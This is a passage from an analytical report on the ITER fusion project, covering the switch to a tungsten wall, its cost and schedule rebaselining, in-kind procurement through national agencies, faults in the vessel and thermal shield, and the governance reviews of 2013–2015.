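Operators will develop the method at up to 7.5 MA and then raise the current in steps of about 2.5 MA to 15 MA. According to Yoon and colleagues, this work can fully test protection during the current quench, but the plasmas will hold only about 60 MJ of heat, compared with 350 MJ later. It also cannot test the method against the runaway electrons that deuterium-tritium operation adds. Tritium emits fast electrons as it decays, and gamma rays from the radioactive structure knock others loose. Injection schemes that kept runaways moderate in simulations without these electrons failed in simulations that included them.

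That test has to wait until the final, water-cooled wall is installed. Operators will add tritium to hydrogen plasmas in small steps, starting at 7.5 MA, before the machine has become very radioactive. If runaways ruin some panels, they will be much easier to replace at that stage than after a deuterium-tritium campaign.

### Did manufacture begin too early?

Pitts and colleagues present the change as the result of learning. They argue that far more is known about tungsten now than in 2007, and that the switch is much less risky than it would have been then. The dates support them, since ASDEX Upgrade began running with a full tungsten wall only in 2007, too late for the designers of 2001 to use its results.

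There is also good evidence that manufacturing got ahead of the design. When the armour changed, suppliers had finished several full-size beryllium prototypes, and more than half of the shield blocks that carry the wall panels already existed. Engineers now have to make each new panel thicker or thinner to fit those blocks. They are testing tungsten samples while factories make the panels' steel and copper parts, which Barabaschi calls "a delicate balance to design, qualify, and manufacture simultaneously". In May 2025, a year after the project proposed the plan, ITER Organization's *ITER publishes research plan R&D needs* (2025) announced a 32-page list of open issues that included unfinished system designs.

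The first wall is a weaker example of manufacturing too early than the in-vessel coils, because it is installed late and its panels are designed to be replaced. The delay in changing its material is harder to defend. ITER chose an all-tungsten divertor in 2013, and Loarte and colleagues trace the 7 MA limit for beryllium to a 2015 study. The 2016 plan still kept the beryllium wall, and the project reconsidered it only in 2023, after faulty vessel sectors and thermal shields had made that plan unworkable.

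## Baselines: how the cost and the schedule moved

The switch to tungsten was part of a new plan for the whole project, the third in fourteen years. Each plan raised the cost and delayed the first use of deuterium-tritium (DT) fuel.

### How managers measure progress

A baseline is a reference plan with an agreed scope, schedule and cost, against which managers measure progress (ITER, 2024). Rebaselining means replacing the plan, usually because the project has fallen behind it. A contingency is money or time that planners add for problems they expect but cannot yet specify.

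Managers track progress with two ratios, which are usually defined as follows:

schedule performance index = planned cost of the work done / planned cost of the work due by now

cost performance index = planned cost of the work done / actual cost of that work

A value above 1 is good for both indices. Suppose a project should have completed 100 million euros' worth of work by now. If it has completed 103 million euros' worth and spent 90 million, its schedule index is 1.03 and its cost index is 1.14.

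Both indices use only the current plan as their reference, so adopting a new plan removes earlier delays from them. The 2016 plan scheduled ITER's first plasma for December 2025. That month, only three of the nine sector modules were in the pit, but the schedule index for the previous two years was 1.03.

### Five plans since 2001

The table shows each cost as stated in the plan or by its managers. The amounts are in different years' money, so the differences between them include inflation.

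| Plan | Stated cost | Price year | First plasma | DT operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 design | 2.8 billion dollars in direct costs, later restated as 5.9 billion euros | 1989 for dollars, 2008 for euros | no calendar date | no calendar date |
| 2006 Agreement | about 5 billion euros | unstated | 2016 | – |
| 2010 baseline | about 15 billion euros | 2008 for Europe's share | November 2019 | March 2027 |
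| 2016 baseline | about 4 billion euros more | unstated | December 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 baseline | about 5 billion euros more | unstated | replaced by research operation from 2034, with full current in 2036 | 2039, with a gain of 10 or more in 2044 |

The 2006 cost comes from Physics Today's *US taking a hard look at its involvement in ITER*, and the 2010 cost comes from the newsletter item *ITER Council Approves New Project Baseline; Names New Director* (2010). FuseNet's *ITER council confirms new first plasma date* (2016) reports the €4 billion increase, and Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports the €5 billion increase.

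The first increase in ITER's estimated construction cost was proportionally the largest. In 2008 euros, the estimate rose from 5.9 billion in the 2001 plan to about 15 billion in 2010, two and a half times as much, before the tokamak's main parts had been built.

From 2006 onwards, each plan put the start of operation nine or ten years in the future. The planned start of DT operation was almost 17 years away in July 2010 and still about 15 years away in June 2024.

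The target date of November 2019 assumed that everything went well, and the project's own analysis put a late finish at July 2021. In 2014 Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the US Energy Department could not set a baseline even for the American share, partly because the international schedule was unreliable. Bernard Bigot, who became ITER's director-general in 2015, called the old schedule "totally unrealistic".

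His own plan aimed for December 2025, which the European Commission described as the earliest technically achievable date, and the Commission noted that the schedule contained no contingency. Such a schedule was almost certain to slip. The external reviewers warned that the estimates "cannot yet be considered to be reliable", according to Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats*. The 2024 plan is more cautious in at least one respect, since its 18 months for testing the assembled machine include six months of contingency.

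### Two meanings of "first plasma"

In the 2016 plan, first plasma meant a brief test with hydrogen at 100,000 amperes, less than 1 per cent of ITER's full current. The machine would have lacked its divertor and the shield blocks that protect the vacuum vessel, because factories could not deliver them in time. Four more stages of assembly and operation would have followed, with full current in 2033. The project's chief scientist said in a presentation, *The ITER Project*, that the test had "minimal scientific value" (Becoulet, 2024).

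The 2024 plan drops this test. Crews will install the divertor, the shield blocks, a temporary wall and much of the heating before the machine starts up in 2034. Physicists will then have 27 months for research, with H-mode in deuterium planned for 2035 and the full plasma current of 15 million amperes for 2036.

Comparing 2025 with 2034 therefore exaggerates the delay. Günter (2024), writing as scientific director of Germany's plasma physics institute, also says in *The implications of the new ITER schedule* that the new baseline is not comparable with the original schedule. The ITER Organization prefers to compare the dates for full current, which moved by three years, and for DT operation, which moved by four. These comparisons are fair, but they start from the 2016 plan, which had already delayed DT operation by eight years, so the total delay since the 2010 plan is twelve years.

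The new plan recovers time by combining assembly stages. It allows only two years from start-up to full current, compared with about eight in the 2016 plan, so a serious fault in the more complete machine could use up much of the time saved. The main goal, a plasma gain of ten, is due five years after DT operation begins.

### Why there is no single total

Members deliver nine-tenths of their contributions as finished components, systems or buildings, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The project values these in a notional currency, the ITER unit of account, worth 1,000 dollars at 1989 prices. Slides by Holtkamp (2009), then the project's deputy director-general, list Japan's conductor for the central solenoid at 90,000 units, or 90 million dollars in 1989 money. A member receives the agreed credit for a component whatever its factories charge, so the units track how much of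 its share each member has delivered but not how much it has spent.

Members keep their own accounts under their own rules and do not report their cost estimates to the ITER Organization. Physics Today's *ITER disputes DOE's cost estimate of fusion project* (2018) reports that the US added a contingency of nearly 50 per cent and Europe 10 per cent, while China, Japan and South Korea added none. Prices also differ among members. In 2016 the ITER Organization estimated the total cost up to first plasma at $20 billion to $25 billion. According to Physics Today's *The US should remain in the ITER project for now* (2016), this implied an American share of at most $2.5 billion, but the Energy Department expected to pay $3.2 billion over the same period.

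Any total is therefore an extrapolation from incomplete accounts, and the answer depends heavily on whose costs one starts from.

### Claims of 22, 65 and 32 billion dollars

In April 2018 Paul Dabbar, the US Energy Department's undersecretary for science, told a Senate subcommittee that building ITER would cost $65 billion. His department had taken $6.4 billion, the top of its range for the American contribution, and scaled it up to the whole project. Bigot replied that the cost was $22 billion, as it had been in 2016.

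Dabbar's figure is a poor guide to what the members will pay, because it applies American prices and an American contingency to all of them. Without a 50 per cent contingency, the figure would be about 43 billion dollars. Dabbar himself told the senators that ITER's own cost estimates were "reasonable".

Bigot's figure is hard to reconcile with Europe's budget. Europe expected to pay 11.7 billion euros, including contingency, for its 45.6 per cent share, which implies a total of 25.6 billion euros. Bigot argued that the real total would be lower because China, India, South Korea and Russia, which together bear 36 per cent of the cost, pay 15 to 20 per cent less than Europe for the same work. This correction lowers the total only to about 24 billion euros, or 30 billion dollars at the exchange rate of the time. Leaving out Europe's contingency as well lowers it to about 22 billion euros, so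 Bigot's figure would fit better if it were in euros rather than dollars.

The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, gives two conflicting series of cost figures. Its summary starts at $10 billion and adds $5.2 billion for each of the last two plans, for a total of $20.4 billion. Its closing section starts at $12 billion in 2006, or $18 billion in 2023 dollars. It gives $27 billion for 2014, also in 2023 dollars, and adds $5.4 billion for the newest plan, for a total of $32.4 billion. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying The Economist, used the second series. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026) repeats the first.

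The starting figure of 12 billion dollars probably includes the cost of running ITER for many years. Before the 2010 baseline, the whole project was expected to cost 10 billion euros, according to Agence Europe's *ITER to start work in 2018 most likely with increased budget*, and construction alone about 5 billion. If the starting figure does include running costs, the rise from 18 to 32.4 billion understates how much construction costs have grown.

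In 2024, the ITER Organization announced the increase of 5 billion euros while it was still discussing costs with its Council. Added to the 24 billion derived from Europe's budget, that makes 29 billion euros. The Congressional Research Service's higher total is worth about 30 billion. The two estimates mix price years and may not cover exactly the same things, but 30 billion euros, give or take several billion, is a reasonable figure for construction.

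### What caused the increases

The original cost estimate was too low. Rem Haange, a senior manager at the ITER Organization, said that the estimators had worked "in a very optimistic way", according to Physics Today's *Cost increases at fusion project going critical*. They had used Canadian wages, which were low at the time, because Canada was bidding to host the machine. Stainless steel and nickel alloys later became much more expensive.

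At least one member, the US, had reason to doubt the price before it signed the Agreement. In 2002 American reviewers found the 5 billion dollar estimate well supported and called the design and research behind it "unusually mature". But by 2005 the US had used quotations from its own industry to revise the estimate for its share, which rose from 513 to 792 million dollars before contingency. About 100 million of the new figure was for running a project office, but the rest was still a third more than the project's prices implied.

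The unfinished design of 2001 made the estimates worse, because manufacturers cannot price a part accurately without detailed drawings and tolerances. Nobody has worked out how much of the cost increase came from the incomplete design and how much from optimistic pricing, and this may be impossible because the estimators were pricing unfinished designs.

The way ITER was organised added to both its cost and its delays. Barabaschi (2026), in *ITER*, slides for a symposium in Tokyo, lists organisational complexity and political compromises first among the causes of the cost, followed by technical complexity, growing requirements and the problems of building something for the first time. Barabaschi thinks that ITER could have been cheaper and faster to build if the members had avoided awkward divisions of work and brought in manufacturers during the design phase. He also warns that a smaller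 machine is not always cheaper, because cramped spaces complicate assembly. The designers of 2001 had saved money mainly by making ITER smaller. Delays then raised the cost further, and part of the 4 billion euros added in 2016 paid for extra staff and a longer construction period.

ITER mainly blames the delay after 2016 on the pandemic, which slowed factories, inspections and shipping, and on the repair of defective components. But in October 2023 Barabaschi said the project would have missed its 2025 date even without these problems, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*. He had an interest in saying so, since he had inherited the schedule from Bigot, but his claim is credible because the plan had no contingency. The ITER Organization also admits that some of its planning for manufacture and assembly was too optimistic.

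Licensing had a smaller visible effect. In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly because of concerns about radiation shielding. The ITER Organization must also submit a safety file on the vacuum vessel before it can get permission to weld the sectors together. More recently the regulator agreed to exempt the vessel from French rules for pressure equipment, a change that ITER (2026) expects to save time and money. There is no public estimate of how long licensing has delayed the project.

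### How much of the overrun physics explains

Only two of the changes made for physics reasons have public cost estimates. Janeschitz estimated the 2007 design changes at 150 million euros, and the Energy Department told the Congressional Research Service that the change to a tungsten wall will cost about 1 billion dollars. Together they come to about 1.1 billion euros. If construction costs have risen from 6 to 30 billion euros, these changes explain about 5 per cent of the increase.

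Physics problems matter more in the newest plan, where the tungsten wall alone accounts for about a fifth of the added cost. Safety was also a reason for the change to tungsten, so physics explains only part of that share.

The true cost of physics is probably higher than 1.1 billion euros, because the 2007 estimate was incomplete. But it would have to be about ten times higher to explain half of the overrun, and the record contains no evidence of that.

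Physics also explains little of the delay in assembly, because the project reconsidered the wall only after other problems had upset the 2016 plan. Uncertain physics affects the schedule more after assembly, when operators will have to learn to control disruptions.

### ITER among other megaprojects

Cost overruns are common in very large projects. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), written with Dan Gardner, he reports that only 8.5 per cent met both their budget and their schedule. In real terms, nuclear power stations cost on average 120 per cent more than planned, and the Olympic Games 157 per cent more.

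By 2010 ITER's estimated cost had risen by about 150 per cent after adjusting for inflation, and it has risen further since. This increase is larger than the average overrun for nuclear power stations, which are among the worst projects for staying on budget, although they are only a rough comparison for an experiment with seven owners.

Flyvbjerg attributes most overruns to optimism and to the advantage promoters gain from a low price. Haange's account supports the first explanation for ITER. The evidence for the second is weaker, because using Canadian wages was defensible while Canada was a candidate host.

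Flyvbjerg recommends starting from the actual cost of similar projects and adjusting from there. If the members had added 120 per cent to the 2001 estimate, they would have expected to pay about 13 billion euros in 2008 money, fairly close to the 15 billion they accepted in 2010.

### Performance since 2024

The project has done well against its newest plan. ITER (2025) reported in November 2025 that its schedule and cost indices had both been above 1.0 in 2024 and 2025. Barabaschi's slides from January 2026 put them at 1.03 and 1.15 respectively for those two years. The Council again praised the project's performance in June 2026, but its press release included no figures.

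A schedule index of 1.03 over two years means a lead of about three weeks. According to Channel 24, the sector modules are almost six months ahead, and the target date for the last one has moved from December 2027 to mid-2027. The modules are on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when the whole project can finish, so their lead matters more than the average lead. The project will benefit only if the welding and the work inside the vessel also stay on schedule.

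The cost index is harder to interpret, and the slides do not define it. A value of 1.15 means that the work cost 13 per cent less than planned, which could reflect efficient work or a plan that overestimated costs. The index probably covers only the ITER Organization's own spending, since members do not share their cost estimates. The period it covers begins in January 2024, about six months before the Council received the plan.

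The 2016 plan also started well. When the Council endorsed it, ITER (2016) pointed to 18 months of strong performance, and FuseNet reported that the project had met all its recent milestones on time or early. By October 2020, the ITER Organization had acknowledged that it could not meet the 2025 date. The present plan has a better basis because the magnets are complete and most of the modules are in place, but two good years are limited evidence for a schedule that runs to 2039.

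The Council's financial commitments have also become more limited. In 2010 it approved an overall project cost with a cap, according to ITER (2010). In 2016 it approved the cost only *ad referendum*, so each member still had to seek approval at home. For the 2024 plan, Barabaschi reports that the Council has signalled its overall approval of the schedule but has approved spending only to the end of 2028, subject to the members' governments. The ITER Organization defines a baseline as including an agreed cost, but the members have not agreed on one for the last five years before research begins in 2034, or for the further assembly required before DT operation.

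## In-kind procurement

ITER's members pay for much of the machine by building parts of it. Each government pays its own companies to make components, then hands over the finished parts. This made it easier for seven governments to join, but Barabaschi counts dividing the work this way among the causes of ITER's high cost.

### From a share to a delivered component

Europe owes five elevenths of the construction cost, about 45 per cent, and each of the other six members owes one eleventh, about 9 per cent. France pays a fifth of Europe's share. Once the machine runs, the shares will change to 34 per cent for Europe, 13 per cent each for Japan and the United States, and 10 per cent each for the other four members, according to the European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017).

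The negotiators valued the components in ITER units of account and gave each member a set that added up to its share. The ITER Organization's *Sharing the ITER pie* puts the in-kind portion of contributions at 90 per cent, while its *ITER Status of In-Kind Procurement* (2015) puts it at 84 per cent. In the 2001 estimate, Europe's share was about 1.7 billion euros in components and 1 billion in cash, or only 63 per cent in kind. Cash has also made up more of the contributions in recent years, when much of the work has been on the site. The ITER Organization's accounts for 2023 show 541 million euros in cash contributions and 82 million in kind, although the credit for a component is often well below its real cost.

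Each member works through a Domestic Agency, which has its own staff and budget and hires companies directly. For each package of work, the agency and the ITER Organization sign a procurement arrangement, which is much like a contract. The project planned about 140 of them. One example is *Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (Minihane, 2012), in which the American agency agrees to supply two instruments for measuring the plasma and the structure that holds them in an opening of the vessel. It is worth 4,455 units of account, or about 7.6 million euros in 2014 money. Together with its management annex, *Annex A to Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (Minihane, 2012), it sets out the following steps:

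1. The agency describes how it will choose a supplier. The ITER Organization has 15 days to object, and silence counts as approval. Its staff may advise on the technical quality of the bids but normally have no say on price.
2. The supplier writes a quality plan and an inspection plan, which the agency and then the ITER Organization must accept. The inspection plan includes hold points, where work stops until an inspector clears it.
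3. When the agency reaches a milestone, it sends evidence and asks for credit. The ITER Organization has 45 days to answer, and silence again counts as approval.
4. The agency ships the component and bears the risk of loss or damage until it reaches the site. Europe, as host, pays for the last stretch from the port or airport near Marseille.
5. The ITER Organization inspects the component and becomes its owner after a preliminary acceptance.

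The agency manages all contact between the ITER Organization and the supplier. If the ITER Organization doubts the quality of the work and wants an unscheduled inspection, it must explain its concerns and agree a date with the agency. American export rules can add further delay, because visitors from countries the US government considers sensitive need at least 60 to 90 days' notice. Yet the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* makes the director-general responsible for the "quality and fitness" of the components, even though he can reach the companies that make them only through the agency.

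The first arrangements were weaker than this one. At the end of October 2007 the ITER Organization had only 194 staff, according to Janeschitz. It signed its first arrangements in 2007 and 2008, when it had some early quality documents but no other procedures or templates. In 2013 it began updating all the signed arrangements, with one amendment for each agency.

### Who pays when costs rise

A member's credit for a component is fixed, so the member bears any increase in its factories' prices. The ITER Organization warned in slides from 2015 that the real cost of a component may be several times its credit.

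Design changes also raised the agencies' costs. Both sides must sign an amendment before a change to an arrangement takes effect, and the ITER Organization adjusts the credits every year to reflect extra work, but an agency cannot use credits to pay its manufacturers. The European Commission holds the ITER Organization largely responsible for the changes, and says that it did not bear their cost directly because the agencies paid from their own budgets. By December 2015 Europe's agency had a cost overrun of more than 2 billion euros on its contributions. The tokamak buildings were a particular problem because their specifications kept changing as engineers redesigned the equipment inside them and as safety requirements rose after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

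In 2015 the ITER Council adopted rules for a Reserve Fund that covers the agencies' extra costs when the ITER Organization changes a design. All members pay into it according to their shares. If a change adds 11 million euros to the cost of a Korean component, for example, Europe pays 5 million, and Korea and the other five members pay 1 million each, whereas Korea would pay the full amount without the fund. The director-general controls the fund, so he now has a financial reason to refuse unnecessary changes.

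The table combines the European Commission's account with the terms of the American arrangement. Other arrangements may differ in detail.

| Event | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Factories charge more than expected | The member |
| The ITER Organization changes the design | Mainly the member until 2015, then all seven through the Reserve Fund |
| French safety rules change after signature | The two sides negotiate |
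| The ITER Organization postpones delivery | The member stores the component for 60 days, then the ITER Organization pays |
| A manufacturing fault appears after acceptance | The member, for up to two years or until first plasma, whichever comes first |
| The member cannot deliver | The member pays the ITER Organization to obtain the component another way |

A two-year warranty is short for a machine that starts up in 2034, because many parts will have been in France for a decade by then. If the arrangements for the large components have similar terms, all seven members will pay for faults that appear only in operation.

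### The magnets

The toroidal field coils and the central solenoid use thin strands of niobium-tin. Barabaschi reports that the world produced about 15 tonnes of it a year before ITER. ITER needed almost 700 tonnes, or about 47 years' output at that rate. Nine manufacturers in China, Europe, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States shared the work, raising production to a peak of 100 tonnes a year and finishing in about eight years.

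Dividing this order made sense because existing production was so small. A single buyer with enough cash could also have ordered from several manufacturers, so the increase in output does not prove that payment in kind was necessary. Payment in kind did, however, give six governments a reason to finance new capacity at home. The drawback was that strands from nine manufacturers all needed testing. The ITER Organization paid CERN, the particle physics laboratory, to run a reference laboratory for superconductors, according to CERN Courier's *CERN and ITER cooperate* (2014).

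Another 13 suppliers, with more than 30 subcontractors, twisted the strands into cables and enclosed them in steel. Six members sent their conductors for the toroidal field coils to factories in Europe and Japan. The members then built the coils in very different ways.

| Coils | Where | How |
|---|---|---|
| Toroidal field, 18 and a spare | Europe 10 | Three groups of companies, each responsible for a different stage |
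| | Japan 9 | Two suppliers, each managing the whole process |
| Poloidal field, 6 | Europe 4 | Six suppliers, with a factory at the ITER site because some coils were too wide for public roads |
| | Russia 1, China 1 | Local companies working with research institutes |
| Central solenoid, 6 modules and a spare | United States | One supplier managing the whole process |

Europe's agency bought a poloidal coil in China as part of Europe's contribution, which shows that members can trade work with each other when both sides agree.

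The last magnets were finished in 2025, about 17 years after production began. *The ITER project progress* (Becoulet, 2025) reports that one solenoid module was damaged during testing, but the Americans had made a spare, and the damaged module will become the new spare after repair. In 2023 the project decided to build a test facility in France, where it planned to cool about five of the 18 toroidal field coils to their operating temperature before installation and run them at half their operating current. This should reveal some faults while a coil is still easy to reach, though most of the coils will be installed without this test.

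Europe and Japan each had to develop a production line for the same type of large coil. Two lines finished sooner than one would have, and they protected the project if either one failed. Nobody can say whether this was worth the cost of the extra tooling, because the members do not report what they spent.

Work on the divertor is divided more awkwardly. Japan makes the outer targets, Europe makes the inner targets and the supporting bodies, and Russia, which has kept supplying ITER during its war in Ukraine, makes the domes between the targets. All these parts go to China, where a group of companies and institutes assembles them for shipment to France. The surface of a target may deviate by no more than a quarter of a millimetre over 1.5 metres. A late or inaccurate part from any of the three suppliers can delay assembly.

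### The vacuum vessel and the thermal shield

Europe was going to make seven of the nine vessel sectors and Korea two, but Korea later took over two of Europe's. The edges of neighbouring sectors must match closely enough for workers to weld the joints and inspect the welds. This is difficult because each sector is itself a large welded structure, and steel distorts as it cools after welding.

A November 2013 decision requires the ITER Organization to get permission from ASN, the French nuclear safety authority, before it assembles the tokamak inside the cryostat. The organization applied in March 2020. While ASN was considering the application, its inspectors found reports of dimensional faults in sectors 1 and 6 and asked whether these affected the tests meant to prove the welding method, according to an ASN inspection letter. In its annual report for 2021, ASN said the design of the vessel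 and its equipment was not yet advanced enough.

The ITER Organization expected permission on 1 February 2022. ASN (2022) refused it a week earlier because the organization had not checked the weights and loads against the finished design. In the same letter, ASN urged the organization to avoid hard-to-reverse work on the faulty sectors so that they could still be repaired. In *Tokamak assembly hold point*, Perrier (2022), the ITER Organization's head of safety, described such holds as a normal part of nuclear licensing.

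Crews still lowered the first module, built around sector 6, into the pit that May, a step they could reverse and later did. According to Becoulet's slides, the project already knew about the faults in the edges but only later judged that they made welding in the pit too difficult. ASN's refusal may therefore have saved the project time, because welders might otherwise have started joining sectors before anyone recognised how serious the mismatch was. The hold on welding was still in force in October 2025, when Barabaschi listed two sets of safety documents that ASN's successor needed before it could allow the work.

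To repair the edges, workers welded on extra metal, mostly by hand, and then cut it to shape with portable milling machines developed for the job. Welders will also now position all nine sectors in the pit and weld them at the same time, instead of joining them in groups of three as previously planned.

The thermal shield, supplied entirely by Korea, had a different fault. An inspection after delivery found three leaks in its cooling pipes. Traces of chloride had remained near the welds, where they slowly cracked the stressed steel. Removing the cracks was not practical, so the project replaced all the pipes with ones of a more corrosion-resistant steel. Workers also cut 2 millimetres off the panels near the welds to remove any remaining chloride. They ground the silver coating off the rest and polished the bare steel, which radiates little heat when smooth. As a precaution, the ITER Organization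 ordered at least three new shield sectors.

In 2022 Barabaschi warned that fixing the two problems would take "months, even years", according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 2025 he expected the last shield repairs to finish in early 2026.

### Did splitting the work cause the faults?

Korean and European manufacturers both missed the tolerances on the vessel sectors, a component that nobody had built before. Sectors 1, 6, 7 and 8 from Korea and sectors 4 and 5 from Europe all needed repairs. Differences between Korean and European manufacturing cannot explain the poor fit, because sectors from the same place would then have fitted together. The thermal shield is an even clearer example of a problem that such differences cannot explain, because one member made all of it.

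The in-kind system may still have made the faults easier to miss or to tolerate. ASN's inspection of ITER's handling of the faulty sectors that February was about the supervision of outside contractors (ASN, 2022). In another inspection that year, ASN asked the ITER Organization to make sure it properly recorded the clearing of hold points in its inspection plans. These findings suggest weak supervision but do not show that better supervision would have prevented the faults.

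The worse mistake with the vessel was starting assembly with sectors that the project knew were out of tolerance. The 2016 schedule had no contingency, so managers had a strong reason to proceed, and they would have had the same reason if they had paid cash for the sectors.

The system probably did more to complicate the repairs. Sector 5 was still at its European supplier, which could correct it in the factory. The four Korean sectors were already in France, far from the company that had built them. They would have been just as far away if the ITER Organization had bought them directly, but it would have had its own contract with the manufacturer. Instead, any claim had to go through the Korean agency. There seems to be no public account of how Korea, Europe and the ITER Organization divided the cost of the repairs.

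### Industry at home or control at the centre

In-kind procurement benefits the members' own industries. By the end of 2015, Europe had awarded contracts and grants worth about 3.6 billion euros for ITER, and companies in at least 20 countries had received some of the money. Japan's agency had signed 800 contracts with industry by 2019, according to the ITER Organization. Companies that make superconducting coils or divertor targets for ITER also learn skills that their countries will need if they build their own fusion plants. In 1998 no government was ready to pay for the larger ITER, and it seems unlikely that seven legislatures would later have sent most of the money for the smaller one to a central body in France.

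In return, the members gave up much of the advantage of having a single customer. Seven agencies had to learn to manage nuclear construction, and Europe's agency struggled. An internal assessment in 2009 found that it lacked a project culture and industrial expertise, and five people served as its director between 2007 and 2015. The central organization also cannot move work away from a slow supplier on its own, because the ITER Agreement allows the Council to reassign components only with the consent of the members concerned. Members do sometimes consent, as they did to the transfer of two vessel sectors to Korea.

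CERN's member states contribute mainly cash, in proportion to their national income, and the laboratory designs its accelerators and buys most of the parts by competitive tender. For its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, three companies built 1,232 bending magnets to CERN's design, using superconducting cable that CERN supplied. Some non-member countries contributed components in kind, but CERN bought most of the machine itself. It could therefore compare the three companies' work directly and deal with problems without going through a national agency.

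Buying with cash did not prevent serious faults or cost overruns at CERN. In September 2008, days after the LHC started up, an electrical connection between two magnets failed and damaged a long section of the machine, and repairs took more than a year. The LHC's overruns were much smaller than ITER's, but CERN had to pay for them itself. CERN Courier reports that repaying the LHC loans was one reason the laboratory could not take on large new projects between 2007 and 2012. A central buyer that pays for its own overruns has a strong reason to control costs, which the ITER Organization lacked when the agencies paid for its design changes.

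CERN's other advantage was half a century of experience building accelerators, whereas the ITER Organization had to recruit staff and place orders at the same time. ITER's magnet designs needed many more detailed studies before the agencies could start manufacturing, and the ITER Organization did not have enough people to do them, so it turned to CERN. By 2014 the two had signed 18 agreements, worth more than 14 million Swiss francs and equivalent to 80 to 90 person-years of work. The magazine credits this work's success to technically competent managers on both sides, who checked results instead of time sheets. CERN publishes the magazine, so this is partly self-praise. But the agreements show that a central organisation can buy some of the expertise it lacks, even when its members supply most of the hardware.

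## Who decides: authority and governance reviews

The head of a large construction project can normally set its scope, spend its money and direct the people who build it. ITER's members divided these powers among the Council, the director-general and their own seven Domestic Agencies. A 2013 management assessment attributed much of the project's delay to how these bodies worked together, and two directors-general have since tried to make the arrangement work.

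### Three powers in the 2006 Agreement

The Council, on which each member has up to four representatives, controls the project's scope. The ITER Agreement defines the machine by referring to the 2001 design report and any supplementary technical documents that the Council adopts. The director-general submits the supplementary documents but cannot approve them.

Control over spending is more divided. The Council sets the total budget for each phase and the ITER Organization's annual budget within it. But each government funds its own agency, so the Council does not control what most components cost.

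The director-general directs only the central staff, who may not take instructions from any government. The Agreement's 29 articles mention the Domestic Agencies in a single sentence, which requires each member to deliver its contributions through such an agency. No article lets the director-general give an agency orders, although he is responsible for the quality of what it delivers.

| Decision | Who decides | Rule |
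|---|---|---|
| Total budget for each phase, changes to cost sharing | Council | Unanimity |
| Choice of director-general | Council | Unanimity |
| Management structure and size of the staff | Council, on the director-general's proposal | Unanimity |
| Annual budget and yearly update of the project plan | Council | Consensus, otherwise a weighted vote |
| Technical documents that change the design | Council | Consensus, otherwise a weighted vote |
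| Moving a component from one member to another | Council | As above, and the members concerned must consent |
| Safety and licensing | Council | As above, and Europe must agree |
| Hiring and directing central staff | Director-general | Staff regulations, which need unanimity |
| Amending the Agreement | All seven members | Unanimity in the Council, then ratification by each member |

The Council can outvote a member on many questions, including changes to the design. The voting weights must reflect the members' contributions, but the Agreement leaves the exact numbers and the required majority to the Council's own rules. If votes matched the construction shares and a simple majority were enough, Europe and any one other member could carry a decision with six elevenths of the votes. But an expensive design change may exceed the total budget, which can be raised only if all seven members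 agree.

The Agreement also lacks a binding way to settle disputes between the ITER Organization and a member. The Council's chair can mediate for up to 60 days, but only recommends a solution, and arbitration requires both sides to agree to it.

### The 2013 management assessment

Every two years the Council must appoint an independent assessor to judge whether the ITER Organization's management is sound. The Council decides the scope of the assessment. The assessor works from the organization's records, has full access to its staff and reports only to the Council.

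The Council chose an American firm, Madia & Associates, for the third assessment. Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014) names the team as William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory; Charles Shank, an emeritus professor at Berkeley; and T. J. Glauthier, a former US deputy secretary of energy. All three were American, and Congress was losing patience with ITER at the time, but that does not explain the findings, because an Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011.

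The fullest account of the governance reviews is a 2014 news article in Science. The assessors found that political considerations often swayed Council votes and that the Council acted only when all members agreed, which did great damage to the project's cost and schedule. The ITER Agreement allowed members to decide many questions by vote without unanimity, so the paralysis was partly due to habit.

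Relations between the central staff and the agencies were often hostile. Agencies that lost an argument sometimes went around the central managers and lobbied through their governments' delegates on the Council. The structure makes this easy. The European Commission, for example, represents Europe on the Council and also sits on the governing board of the European agency. Disputes over the design also stopped work on the tokamak's circular foundations for eight months, starting in June 2013.

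The assessors also found that the ITER Organization had too many senior managers, partly because the nationalities of the staff had to match the members' shares of the funding. They recommended removing one level of management. Claessens (2020), in *How to Manage Such a Complex Program*, quotes the summary's description of a culture "more academic and research oriented" than a construction project needs, with long debates and decisions that nobody took responsibility for. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) quotes the summary's warning that the project "could drift out of control".

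The assessors made 11 recommendations, according to Physics Today. They wanted a new director-general sooner than planned, fewer senior managers, a realistic schedule, a stronger nuclear safety culture and better systems engineering, the work of making separately designed parts function together. They also told the Council to act like a board of directors.

### How the assessment became public

In November 2013 the Council announced that it agreed with the findings (ITER Organization, *ITER Council takes important management and technical decisions*, 2013). At a special session on 13 February 2014 it unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation. It also restricted the report to its own members and a few senior managers. Robert Iotti, the American nuclear engineer who chaired the Council, told Science that people unfamiliar with the Agreement might have taken the report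 as evidence of "a major failure".

Science published the main findings two weeks later, and by early March the New Yorker had put the executive summary online. The ITER Organization never officially released the full report. Keeping it secret probably harmed the project more than its contents did, since the Council had already accepted the criticism in public.

The assessment was hard on Osamu Motojima, the director-general since 2010. According to Science, he insisted on consensus and met daily with a group of Japanese staff outside the normal management structure. But he had a reasonable defense. In December 2013 he asked the Council for more authority to carry out the reforms (Motojima, 2013), and later said he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best candidates because of their nationality. Iotti replied that Motojima had the power to do so and had not always resisted political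 pressure. The members had also limited their own choice of leader by giving Japan the right to name the first director-general, as consolation for losing the site, and then extending that right to the second.

### Bernard Bigot's reforms

Bernard Bigot, who had run France's atomic energy commission, took over in March 2015. Bigot (2015) says he accepted the job on the basis of an action plan and a pledge of support from the members. Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed* (2015) describes the main changes:

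- An executive project board brought Bigot together with the heads of the seven agencies. If an agency head rejected a decision, the dispute went to the Council, which had to settle it quickly.
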